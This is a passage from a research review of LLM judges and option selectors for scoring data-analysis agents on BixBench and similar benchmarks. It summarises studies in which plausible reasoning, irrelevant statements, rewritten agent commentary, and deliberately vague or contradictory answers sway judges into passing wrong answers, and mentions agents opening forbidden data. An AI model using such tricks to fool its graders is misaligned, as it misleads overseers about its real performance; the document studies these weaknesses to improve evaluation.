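| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% → 62.1% | 49 → 38 | 2 → 15 |

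Five of the six judges became less accurate when they saw the generator's reasoning. The changes for DeepSeek and Claude were only three and two answers, which could easily be chance, but the drops for the two Qwen models are too large for that. GPT-4o, by far the best judge, also did better without the reasoning. So once leniency no longer raised accuracy, no strong judge became more accurate from seeing how the generator had worked out its answer.

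### When a stronger model writes the reasoning

The gains on Natural Questions depended heavily on the generator. This table gives alignment on that dataset for answers from four generators, first without the reasoning and then with it.

| Generator | Answers correct | Qwen3-8B as judge | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 75.8% → 84.0% |
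| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 57.8% → 39.2% | 73.6% → 70.2% | 62.8% → 61.8% | 77.2% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 54.6% → 41.2% | 74.6% → 72.0% | 64.0% → 67.4% | 73.0% → 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 75.8% → 50.6% | 88.0% → 51.6% | 80.4% → 49.0% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

Every judge did much worse when shown reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Claude's rate rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

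This is the result that should worry benchmark designers most, because the agents they test are usually among the strongest models available. Today's judges are stronger than GPT-4o, but so are the models whose reasoning could sway them. It makes little difference whether the judge is the model that wrote the answer. When the Qwen3 models judged their own answers right after giving them, their pass rates were close to those they gave as outside judges shown the reasoning.

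Individual figures from this study should be read with some caution. When shown no reasoning, Claude accepted 43% of Qwen3-8B's answers but only 14% of Qwen3-14B's, although the second set contained more correct answers. Tu and colleagues don't explain this difference. The drop with DeepSeek's reasoning is easier to trust because it is large and appears in all six judges they tested on those answers.

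### What in the reasoning sways a judge

Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning without changing the answers. They added four true but irrelevant statements to the beginning or end of the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, some or all of the statements were false, such as that the orbit takes 100 days.

On a version of Natural Questions where 44.8% of the answers were correct, GPT-4o accepted 48.6% with the original reasoning. It accepted 18.4% when the four true but irrelevant statements about the Earth, water and bones were added at the beginning, and 39.2% when they were added at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0% with the added statements, so it rejected nearly every correct answer. False statements usually lowered acceptance rates further, but adding more of them did not lower the rates steadily.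 GPT-4o accepted 7.8% of the answers with three altered statements and 23.4% with the version that Tu and colleagues call entirely wrong.

A notebook often opens with material that has little to do with the answer, such as package warnings, file listings and a first attempt that crashed. If a selector reacts as these judges did, it could penalize a sound analysis for an untidy start. It might react less strongly, though, because warnings are normal in a notebook, while a remark about Mount Everest is odd in the middle of an unrelated argument.

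The agent's commentary can also mislead the judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting only an agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions and their results unchanged, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% on web tasks. A designer can show the judge the code and its output without the commentary. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) takes a similar approach, giving its graders the code, a timeline of what ran and the final response.

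### From written reasoning to notebooks and options

The judges in this study read prose, while a BixBench selector reads code and its output. A notebook should be more useful than written reasoning, and less misleading, because a printed value such as 0.425 comes from running the code, whereas a model can write anything about a music video. But a notebook can still mislead a selector, since the output of the wrong calculation looks as credible as the output of the right one.

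A strong judge can also check trivia answers against its own memory, which may be how Claude caught so many of Qwen3-8B's mistakes. It can't do this for a question such as how many genes differ in strain 97. There, the notebook may be the only evidence of whether the answer is right, so seeing it could help the judge more. However, the judge also has less knowledge with which to detect a plausible error.

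The answer options are probably the most important difference from the study by Tu and colleagues, which asked whether an answer was true. A response-only selector mainly has to find the option that matches the response, and when the response is a clear number, it needs no further evidence. Seeing the notebook is therefore less likely to improve the choice. A selector that must choose also can't accept or reject everything, so the large swings in pass rate have no direct counterpart. If the selector can refuse, similar swings could appear in how often it does so. A strict selector might refuse whenever the notebook looks messy, and a trusting one might stop refusing altogether.

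*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tests something closer to option selection. Users' pushback sometimes made a model abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen3-32B then read the model's reasoning, without the question or the correct answer, and named the option the reasoning reached, or "N" if it reached none. On one set of questions, the reasoning still pointed to the correct option in 50.7% of the cases where the model abandoned the correct answer (95% interval 39% to 62%). A judge that selected the option from the reasoning would have marked about half of these cases correct by completing a step that the model got wrong, while a judge that used the final answer would have marked none correct.

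### Tests with executed work

Mohammadi's support-desk experiment used real tool calls and their results, so it is closer to a notebook than written reasoning is. Seeing the steps was decisive for errors that left the reply unchanged, but Mohammadi found no measurable benefit for errors that also changed the reply. With the same instruction to check each step, seeing the steps improved the judge's separation of faulty from correct runs by 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.16.

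Those errors were artificial, but Mohammadi also let a model handle 60 requests by itself. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. A judge that read only the replies flagged 11 of these, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. A judge told to check every step flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs and 4 of the 47 others. Seeing the work made the judge much less prone to false alarms but also less likely to notice an unfinished job. The number of runs is small, and the checker can't detect every kind of fault, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been right.

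For a weak judge, the wording of the task can matter more than the evidence. Tu and colleagues showed Llama-3.1 8B the reasoning behind Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions and asked whether it was sure that each answer was correct. It accepted 93.2% of them. When Mohammadi told the same model to look for faults, it flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones.

The closest test for scientific data analysis is *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026). Zhang and Branson asked coding agents to convert the data from eight mouse-brain studies into a common format, which required decisions such as which trials to keep and how finely to divide time. Two human experts each rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions against the researchers' handwritten solutions. Other agents then rated the same decisions, some with the handwritten solutions and some with only the original papers,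 published code and task description. The table treats the first expert's ratings as the truth. That expert rated 159 decisions as mistakes and 1,077 as acceptable.

| Rater | Mistakes caught | Acceptable decisions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 95 (60%) | 59 (5%) |
| Claude, without the solutions | 45 (28%) | 87 (8%) |
| Codex, without the solutions | 89 (56%) | 234 (22%) |
| Claude, with the solutions | 114 (72%) | 219 (20%) |
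| Codex, with the solutions | 137 (86%) | 332 (31%) |

Claude missed nearly three quarters of the mistakes when it could see the agents' code but had no solution to compare it with. In one run, the agent divided time so coarsely that it lost much of the brain activity, yet the model scored higher when trained on the agent's output than on the handwritten solution's, so a judge could easily take the agent's work for good. With the solutions, the judges caught more mistakes than the second expert did, but they also marked many decisions wrong for superficial differences from the solution.

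Zhang and Branson did not test judges that saw only the converted data, so we can't tell how much reading the code helped. The experts also did not fully agree, with the second catching only 60% of what the first called mistakes. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a selector will notice a flawed choice in a BixBench notebook just because it is visible.

A strong judge with detailed instructions can read a trace much as human experts do. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored steps from agents' executed work using a marking guide written for each task, which a BixBench selector does not have. Over 50 steps, each rated on four qualities, its scores correlated at 0.91 with the average of human experts' scores. The study did not compare its scores with those of a judge without the trace.

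Withholding the trace can also leave a judge with almost no evidence. In one *AgentLTL* test, agents had to find the file that defines a given function in a software project. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged from the question and answer alone whether the file was correct. *AgentLTL* reports that the judge's verdicts were correct 62.8% of the time under the standard instructions. About 64% of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have done as well. The judge that received the trace was asked whether the trace supported the answer, not whether the answer was correct, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the trace helped.

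When someone can rerun the tools, a program can check an answer against what happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that such checks ranked models differently from judges that compared answers with a stored reference. The stored reference contradicted the request in 38% of the tasks where the researchers could verify it, which is one reason to take the checks seriously.

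### Judging the response against a reference

If a judge sees only the final response, an agent might win points through clever wording. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, using questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B first answered normally, in three or four sentences. They then answered in three ways designed to fool the judge: at much greater length, vaguely with several possible answers when unsure, and with a likely correct answer near the beginning but a contradictory one near the end. Four judge models compared each response with the reference answer.

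These tricks mostly lowered the scores. When judges could only mark a response correct or incorrect, vague responses to the GPQA questions turned a failure into a pass at most 9.4% of the time. When judges could give partial credit, scores rose in 13% to 49% of cases, counting even the smallest increases. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, a very small model that gave inflated scores and sometimes passed every response in a group.

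The experiment probably makes the judges look somewhat harder to fool than they are. The instructions for writing vague answers told the models that accuracy wasn't required, so scores may have fallen because the answers got worse, not because the judges recognized the vagueness. Khatore and colleagues also used the same instructions for every question, and an agent trained against a particular judge might find a more effective strategy.

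The finding applies most directly to BixBench's open-response score, where the judge has the reference answer. It is less reassuring about option selection. If an agent answers "42.5%, though 27.0% is also possible", a strict judge can reject the response for giving two answers. A selector without a refusal option has to pick one of them, and may well pick the one the agent put first.

A reference answer seems to improve a judge's accuracy more than the agent's work does. In the neuroscience study, Claude caught 28% of mistakes without the handwritten solutions and 72% with them. Chandak and colleagues found that, on competition mathematics, a small model with the reference agreed much better with the truth than a far larger model without it. When Tu and colleagues gave judges the generator's reasoning but no reference, accuracy often fell. BixBench has a reference answer for every question,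 but neither kind of selector is told which option it is.

### Finding the steps that matter

A judge who reads an agent's work also has to tell which parts of it led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for written mathematical reasoning. They took a model's reasoning one step at a time and had the model continue 50 times from each point. The importance of a step is the change it makes to the chance of reaching the original final answer:

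importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from just before it).

Two steps in one solution looked almost alike, and both raised the possibility that the model had made an error. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and increased that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points, and they asked other models to find such steps from the text. Only about 2% of the steps qualified. These judges did better than chance, but the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, scored only about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer than on those that ended in a correct one. Among the 0.5%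 of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in the wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in the correct ones.

*C2-Faith* (2026) found that judges had much more trouble locating an error in a chain of reasoning than detecting that one existed, and that they overrated reasoning with missing steps. A BixBench selector that has to choose between two conflicting numbers in a notebook faces the harder task, because it has to locate where the analysis went wrong.

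The results of Du and colleagues are less discouraging for notebooks for two reasons. First, a calculation can be logically essential to an argument and still have no importance by their measure if the model would almost certainly have done it anyway. Second, code makes many of its connections explicit. If a cell divides 170 by 400, a reader can trace both numbers back to the cells that counted the genes, and a program can do much of that tracing. It's harder to see from the code whether the agent should have counted those genes.

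## Ways to score the answer and the analysis separately

A multiple-choice point on BixBench combines whether the agent gave the right answer with whether its analysis supported that answer. Some recent benchmarks score the two separately. Others drop the selector and use a program to check what the agent produced. Each design either makes the scoring harder for someone else to repeat or limits what the score can measure.

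### Two verdicts for each answer

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, score data-analysis agents for correctness and support separately. For correctness, a judge compares the answer with a reference. The support check has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into the smallest factual claims it contains.
2. For each claim, a search picks out the parts of the agent's record that share numbers, words or exact phrases with it.
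3. A judge model receives the question, the claim and those passages, and decides whether the passages are enough to support the claim. Missing, weak or contradictory evidence counts as no support.

The result is the Grounding Rate:

Grounding Rate = supported claims / all claims in the answers.

The judge can't finish the agent's work because it doesn't read the whole notebook or pick an option. But it can only confirm support for an answer if the search has found that support, and a short answer such as "7" is hard to search for.

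The researchers also gave the name VeriGraph to the agent they trained. It records a number as a claim by calling a function that takes the value from a variable in the running code. Another function records each conclusion with the claims it is based on, so a reader can trace the answer back to the data. Jin, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees where a number came from but not that the agent has described it correctly. An agent could divide 170 by the wrong total and still have a valid link from the data to its answer.

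The table shows overall results on four data-analysis benchmarks. The other agents could also write and run Python.

| Agent | Task score | Grounding Rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph-8B | 73.7 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2 | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4 | 59.5% |
| VeriGraph-8B, trained without complete worked examples | 37.8 | 95.0% |

The first two agents did almost equally well on the tasks but differed by 14 points in how well they supported their claims. The agent in the last row supported nearly all its claims but did badly on the tasks, so the Grounding Rate is useful only alongside a correctness score.

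The comparison between agents is not quite fair, though. For VeriGraph, the search covers the short claims that the agent recorded before answering, which are easy to match with the answer's wording. For the others, it covers the whole run, including the agent's reasoning, so a judge might accept an earlier assertion as support for a later one.

What a benchmark rewards can also change how agents behave. After further training with a reward for final answers alone, the model's Grounding Rate fell from 85.3% to 76.5%, and its task score fell too. The full method also rewards code that runs and conclusions that follow from their premises. For open-ended tasks, a judge sets part of this reward from a summary of at most six messages from the run, each cut to 280 characters. This keeps the judge's input short, but 1,680 characters could easily leave out the cell that computed the answer.

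Jin, Yang and colleagues compared two judge models on 50 sampled cases for each kind of judgement and found that the two usually agreed. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, which reports agreement in more detail, tested agents on 37 physics tasks using simulated laboratory instruments. One model reviewed the agent's reconstructed code and the timeline of what ran, then a second scored the run from 0 to 4 against a list of marking criteria. Both also received the final response, but the agent's private reasoning was withheld because judges tend to favour long, well-presented text and commercial agents expose their reasoning in different formats.

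GPT-5.2 originally scored the 1,850 runs, and the researchers had GPT-5.4 repeat the second stage for 207 of them. The two models gave the same score to 163 runs (79%). GPT-5.4 scored 37 runs one point higher, one run two points higher and six runs one point lower. The two best and two worst agents stayed the same, but some agents in the middle swapped places. Both models worked from the same first-stage review, so if that review missed a bug, they could have agreed because they shared the mistake.

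The study gives each run one grade, but the researchers also sorted the rubric's criteria into measurement and analysis. Agents met 70% to 83% of the measurement criteria but only 28% to 46% of the analysis criteria. The average grade of 1.89 out of 4 does not show this difference. In a follow-up, agents received clean data and only had to analyse it, and the share of analysis criteria they met rose by an average of 26 points. Much of the weakness therefore came from having to run the experiment and analyse it in the same session.

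### Rubrics for the analysis

Phylo's BiomniBench scores the whole run against a rubric that domain experts help to write for each task. The rubrics cover five dimensions:

| Dimension | Example of what the rubric checks |
|---|---|
| Data handling | The merged data have one row per patient |
| Method selection | The agent uses a log-rank test to compare survival |
| Statistical rigor | The agent corrects for multiple testing where appropriate |
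| Source reliability | Citations come from peer-reviewed papers or established databases |
| Reasoning | The agent does not overstate evidence of cause and effect |

Phylo published preliminary scores on fifteen tasks, with two groups of human scientists for comparison:

| Participant | Score |
|---|---|
| Senior pharmaceutical scientists | 68.5 |
| Biomni Lab | 65.0 |
| Edison Analysis | 52.7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 51.4 |
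| Junior scientists | 48.5 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 47.8 |

Fifteen tasks are too few to separate the four lowest scores, and Phylo makes both the benchmark and the leading agent. If the maximum score is 100, the senior scientists lost almost a third of the marks. Some of those losses must be real mistakes, but others could be sound choices that the rubric did not anticipate, and the totals don't show how many.

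Qu and colleagues released the full version, *BiomniBench*, in May 2026 with 100 tasks. Changing the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its steps affected scores more than moving from one generation of models to the next. The benchmark also showed differences between skills that an option selector can't measure. Agents reliably tied their claims to real sources but did worse at choosing methods, interpreting biology and scientific reasoning.

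Rubrics can also penalise valid alternative methods, which is Phylo's objection to answer-only scoring. If a criterion requires a log-rank test, an agent that fits a Cox model, another standard method for survival data, may lose the point even when its choice is defensible.

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *DMAIC-Bench*, a benchmark built on industrial data analysis. After experts reviewed 30 decisions, the researchers changed their scoring program to accept Welch's t-test, a version for groups with unequal variances. BixBench's microRNA question also leaves the choice of t-test open, among other things. LatchBio's *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* limits the problem by using rubrics only for "chokepoints", decisions that should be the same in any plausible solution.

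A rubric score also can't replace checking whether the answer is correct. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 16 tasks from published microscopy studies. A program compared the output files with the original results, and a judge model separately scored the process. Over 282 runs, the two scores correlated at only 0.29, and at 0.09 after excluding runs whose results were almost entirely wrong. The judge gave almost no run a process score below 0.5, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. But judge error probably doesn't fully explain the weak correlation, because a human expert's process scores for 20 runs correlated with the results at −0.03. LatchBio likewise concludes that rubric scores are useful aids but not substitutes for checking the final answer.

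A trace-conditioned selector should not treat a tidy notebook as evidence that the answer is right, because on these microscopy tasks tidiness had little to do with correctness.

Pan and colleagues also measured how often their judge made mistakes. It agreed with a cell biologist on 87% of 922 criteria, but it passed 27% of those that the biologist had failed and failed 7% of those that the biologist had passed. Suppose that a support judge for BixBench made errors at the same rates, and that 10 of every 100 correct answers lacked support. The number it flagged would be

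0.73 × 10 + 0.07 × 90 = 7.3 + 6.3 = 13.6.

Nearly half the flags would be false alarms, so it would be unfair to take points away from individual answers. The overall share is easier to correct. If f is the share of answers flagged, the estimated share without support is

(f − 0.07) / (0.73 − 0.07),

which gives 10% when f is 13.6%. A developer who publishes the judge's error rates therefore lets readers estimate how many answers lack support, even if nobody can be sure which ones.

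When the saved files don't contain enough evidence to decide a criterion, Pan and colleagues leave it out of the score and report the share of such criteria separately. BixBench could do the same for closed systems that don't release their notebooks by recording support as "could not check" instead of treating it as missing.

### Checks that need no selector

BixBench3 uses a program to compare the agent's data files with those of the original studies, so it needs no selector. A file passes if it scores at least 0.80, and the score for a task is the share of its files that pass. Koch and colleagues chose the threshold with the help of domain experts, as the point where a file keeps its main biological meaning.

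On Koch and colleagues' leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon leads with an average score of 0.523, at about $59 per task. Claude Fable 5.1, run with a fallback, scores 0.515, and GPT-6 Sol scores 0.470 at about $13 per task. The difference between the top two means little because there are only 20 tasks.

Running the same program on the same files gives the same score, which neither BixBench protocol guarantees. But the instructions must name the methods, because a valid alternative could produce a different file. BixBench3 therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a plan, not whether it can choose one. Formatting errors can also lower scores considerably. Claude Opus 5 scored well on most tasks but saved some files in the wrong format on three, which reduced its average to 0.41.

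A judge model also reads each BixBench3 run and tags failures such as stopping too early, but the tags do not affect the score. Models with more tags had much lower scores, with a correlation of −0.92. Koch and colleagues explain that the judge also received the run's grades. This may have made it more likely to tag faults in failed runs, so the correlation may overstate how well a judge can recognise bad work from the trace.

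*DMAIC-Bench* has a program check the work and people check the conclusions. Each of its 97 tasks is a chain of analyses in which one result determines whether the next step is valid. In one check, the agent may go on only if the measuring device accounts for at most 30% of the variation in the study and can distinguish at least five categories. The program then compares the agent's methods, reported values and decisions with a reference solution:

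score = H(method recall, method precision, numerical accuracy, decision accuracy) × (1 − misuse) × integrity.

H is the harmonic mean, misuse is a penalty for breaking statistical assumptions, and integrity is 0 if the agent opened data it was not allowed to see and 1 otherwise. Combining everything into one number can hide a serious weakness. An agent that had perfect values for the first three components but got half of its decisions wrong would still have a harmonic mean of 4 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.8.

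The separate results are more informative. In matched cases, 13 models made the right decision 92% of the time when the evidence allowed them to continue, but only 19% when they should have stopped or changed course. The program counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues asked experts to read a sample of the reports, and estimated that agents relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). This is well below the 81% error rate in the traces, which suggests that agents often ran a forbidden analysis without using it in their conclusions. The comparison is rough because the experts read reports from only 11 of the models.

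*DMAIC-Bench* also gives credit for stopping when the evidence justifies it, which BixBench did not do for the question about "all 5 trees". To keep agents from scoring well by always stopping, Peng and colleagues pair each case with a similar one in which continuing is right. When they told agents that stopping was allowed, the highest-scoring agent's rate of correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correct continuations fell from 82% to 67%.

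The agent can also choose from the list directly, without a separate selector. In *OmicsBench* (2026), some answers have fields that the agent must fill from a list of choices, and a program checks the text. This removes the selector's mistakes, but the agent sees the options and can work backward from them, which BixBench's two-stage design prevents. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* uses a compromise in which the agent answers in a controlled vocabulary, often names of cell or gene markers plus symbols for direction, and a vocabulary of many genes reveals less about the answer than a list of four candidates.

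A designer who wants to keep both free text and options could replace the selector with a fixed calculation. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested this on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The model sees options marked with dashes instead of letters and writes out its answer in full. A small language model turns the last sentence of the answer, and each option, into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the meaning). The program then picks the option with the highest cosine similarity to the answer:

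similarity(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|).

The researchers first tested the new method on 1,000 questions made of random words, where a model should get about 25% right. With ordinary lettered options, several models scored above 90% by exploiting the letters, the positions or the pattern of answers in the examples. With the new method, they scored close to 25%. On five real question sets, the method also cut the variance in accuracy caused by reordering the options to about a third of its original level.

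This calculation is easy to repeat and draws on biological knowledge less freely than a large selector does. But a model that compares sentences by meaning may rate 42.5% and 24.5% as very similar, because it doesn't measure numerical distance. The program also picks an option for every answer, however vague, unless the designer sets a minimum similarity. This method would suit BixBench questions whose answers are names or phrases better than the many whose answers are numbers.

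### Two designs applied to the four runs

The table applies two of these designs to the four runs on the genes of strains 97 and 99. The second and third columns give separate verdicts on the response and its support, as in *VeriGraph*. The last column follows BixBench3, with the agent instructed to save the number of genes for strain 97, the number shared with strain 99 and the percentage. The entries follow from the designs and are not experimental results.

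| Run | Response correct? | Trace supports the response? | Saved file correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trace right, response wrong | No | No | Yes |
| Response right but unsupported | Yes | No | No |
| Response too vague | No | Yes | Yes |

Each run gets a different combination of the two verdicts. Half of the responses are correct, but only a quarter are both correct and supported. A benchmark could report both figures. A selector that picks one option can't show this difference, whether or not it has the notebook.

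"Supports" needs a definition, however. Suppose a fifth agent divides 170 by the 630 genes for strain 99 and reports 27.0%. If support only means that the notebook produced the reported figure, this run is scored wrong but supported, like the vague one. If support also means that the calculation answers the question, the judge has to notice the wrong denominator, which is much harder. Checking the percentage in the saved file would reveal the error without a judge.

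The file earns full marks even in the run that told the user 27.0%, so the response still needs a separate verdict. Telling the agent which counts to save also reveals that the percentage should be based on strain 97, which is part of what the question was meant to test.

### What a multiple-choice report should state

Developers will probably go on publishing multiple-choice scores, since the datasets still come with options. A reader needs the following information to interpret one:

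- **Inputs:** whether the selector received only the response or also the notebook, as Weidener and colleagues make clear for their version. If it received the notebook, the report should say whether that included plots and the agent's commentary, and whether anyone shortened it.
- **Model and prompt:** the selector's exact version and settings, the full prompt, whether it reasons before choosing, and what it should do when the response and the notebook disagree.
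- **Options:** the version of the question set, the number of options and the distractors themselves, because their values determine which near misses earn a point.
- **Refusal:** whether the selector could refuse, how many times it did, and whether the instructions told the agent that it could decline to answer.
- **Voting:** how many runs went into each vote, and how the vote treated ties and refusals.
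- **Repeats:** the number of agent runs and the number of selector calls per run, with the spread for each. The report should also mention any retries. *OmicsBench* includes a prompt that tells an agent its last attempt scored too low, and on a single question with four options, a second try would raise the success rate of blind guessing from 25% to 50%.
- **Cross-table:** how many answers were correct in open response only, in multiple choice only, in both and in neither.

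The cross-table shows how many points the selector added and how many it took away, while the totals show only the difference. The table below compares the January 2026 run, which had no refusal option, with an invented run that has the same totals.

| Result | January 2026 run | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both | 100 | 80 |
| Correct in open response only | 0 | 20 |
| Correct in multiple choice only | 32 | 52 |
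| Wrong in both | 73 | 53 |

In the hypothetical run, the selector gave credit for half of the wrong answers, compared with 30% in the real run, and gave none for a fifth of the correct answers.
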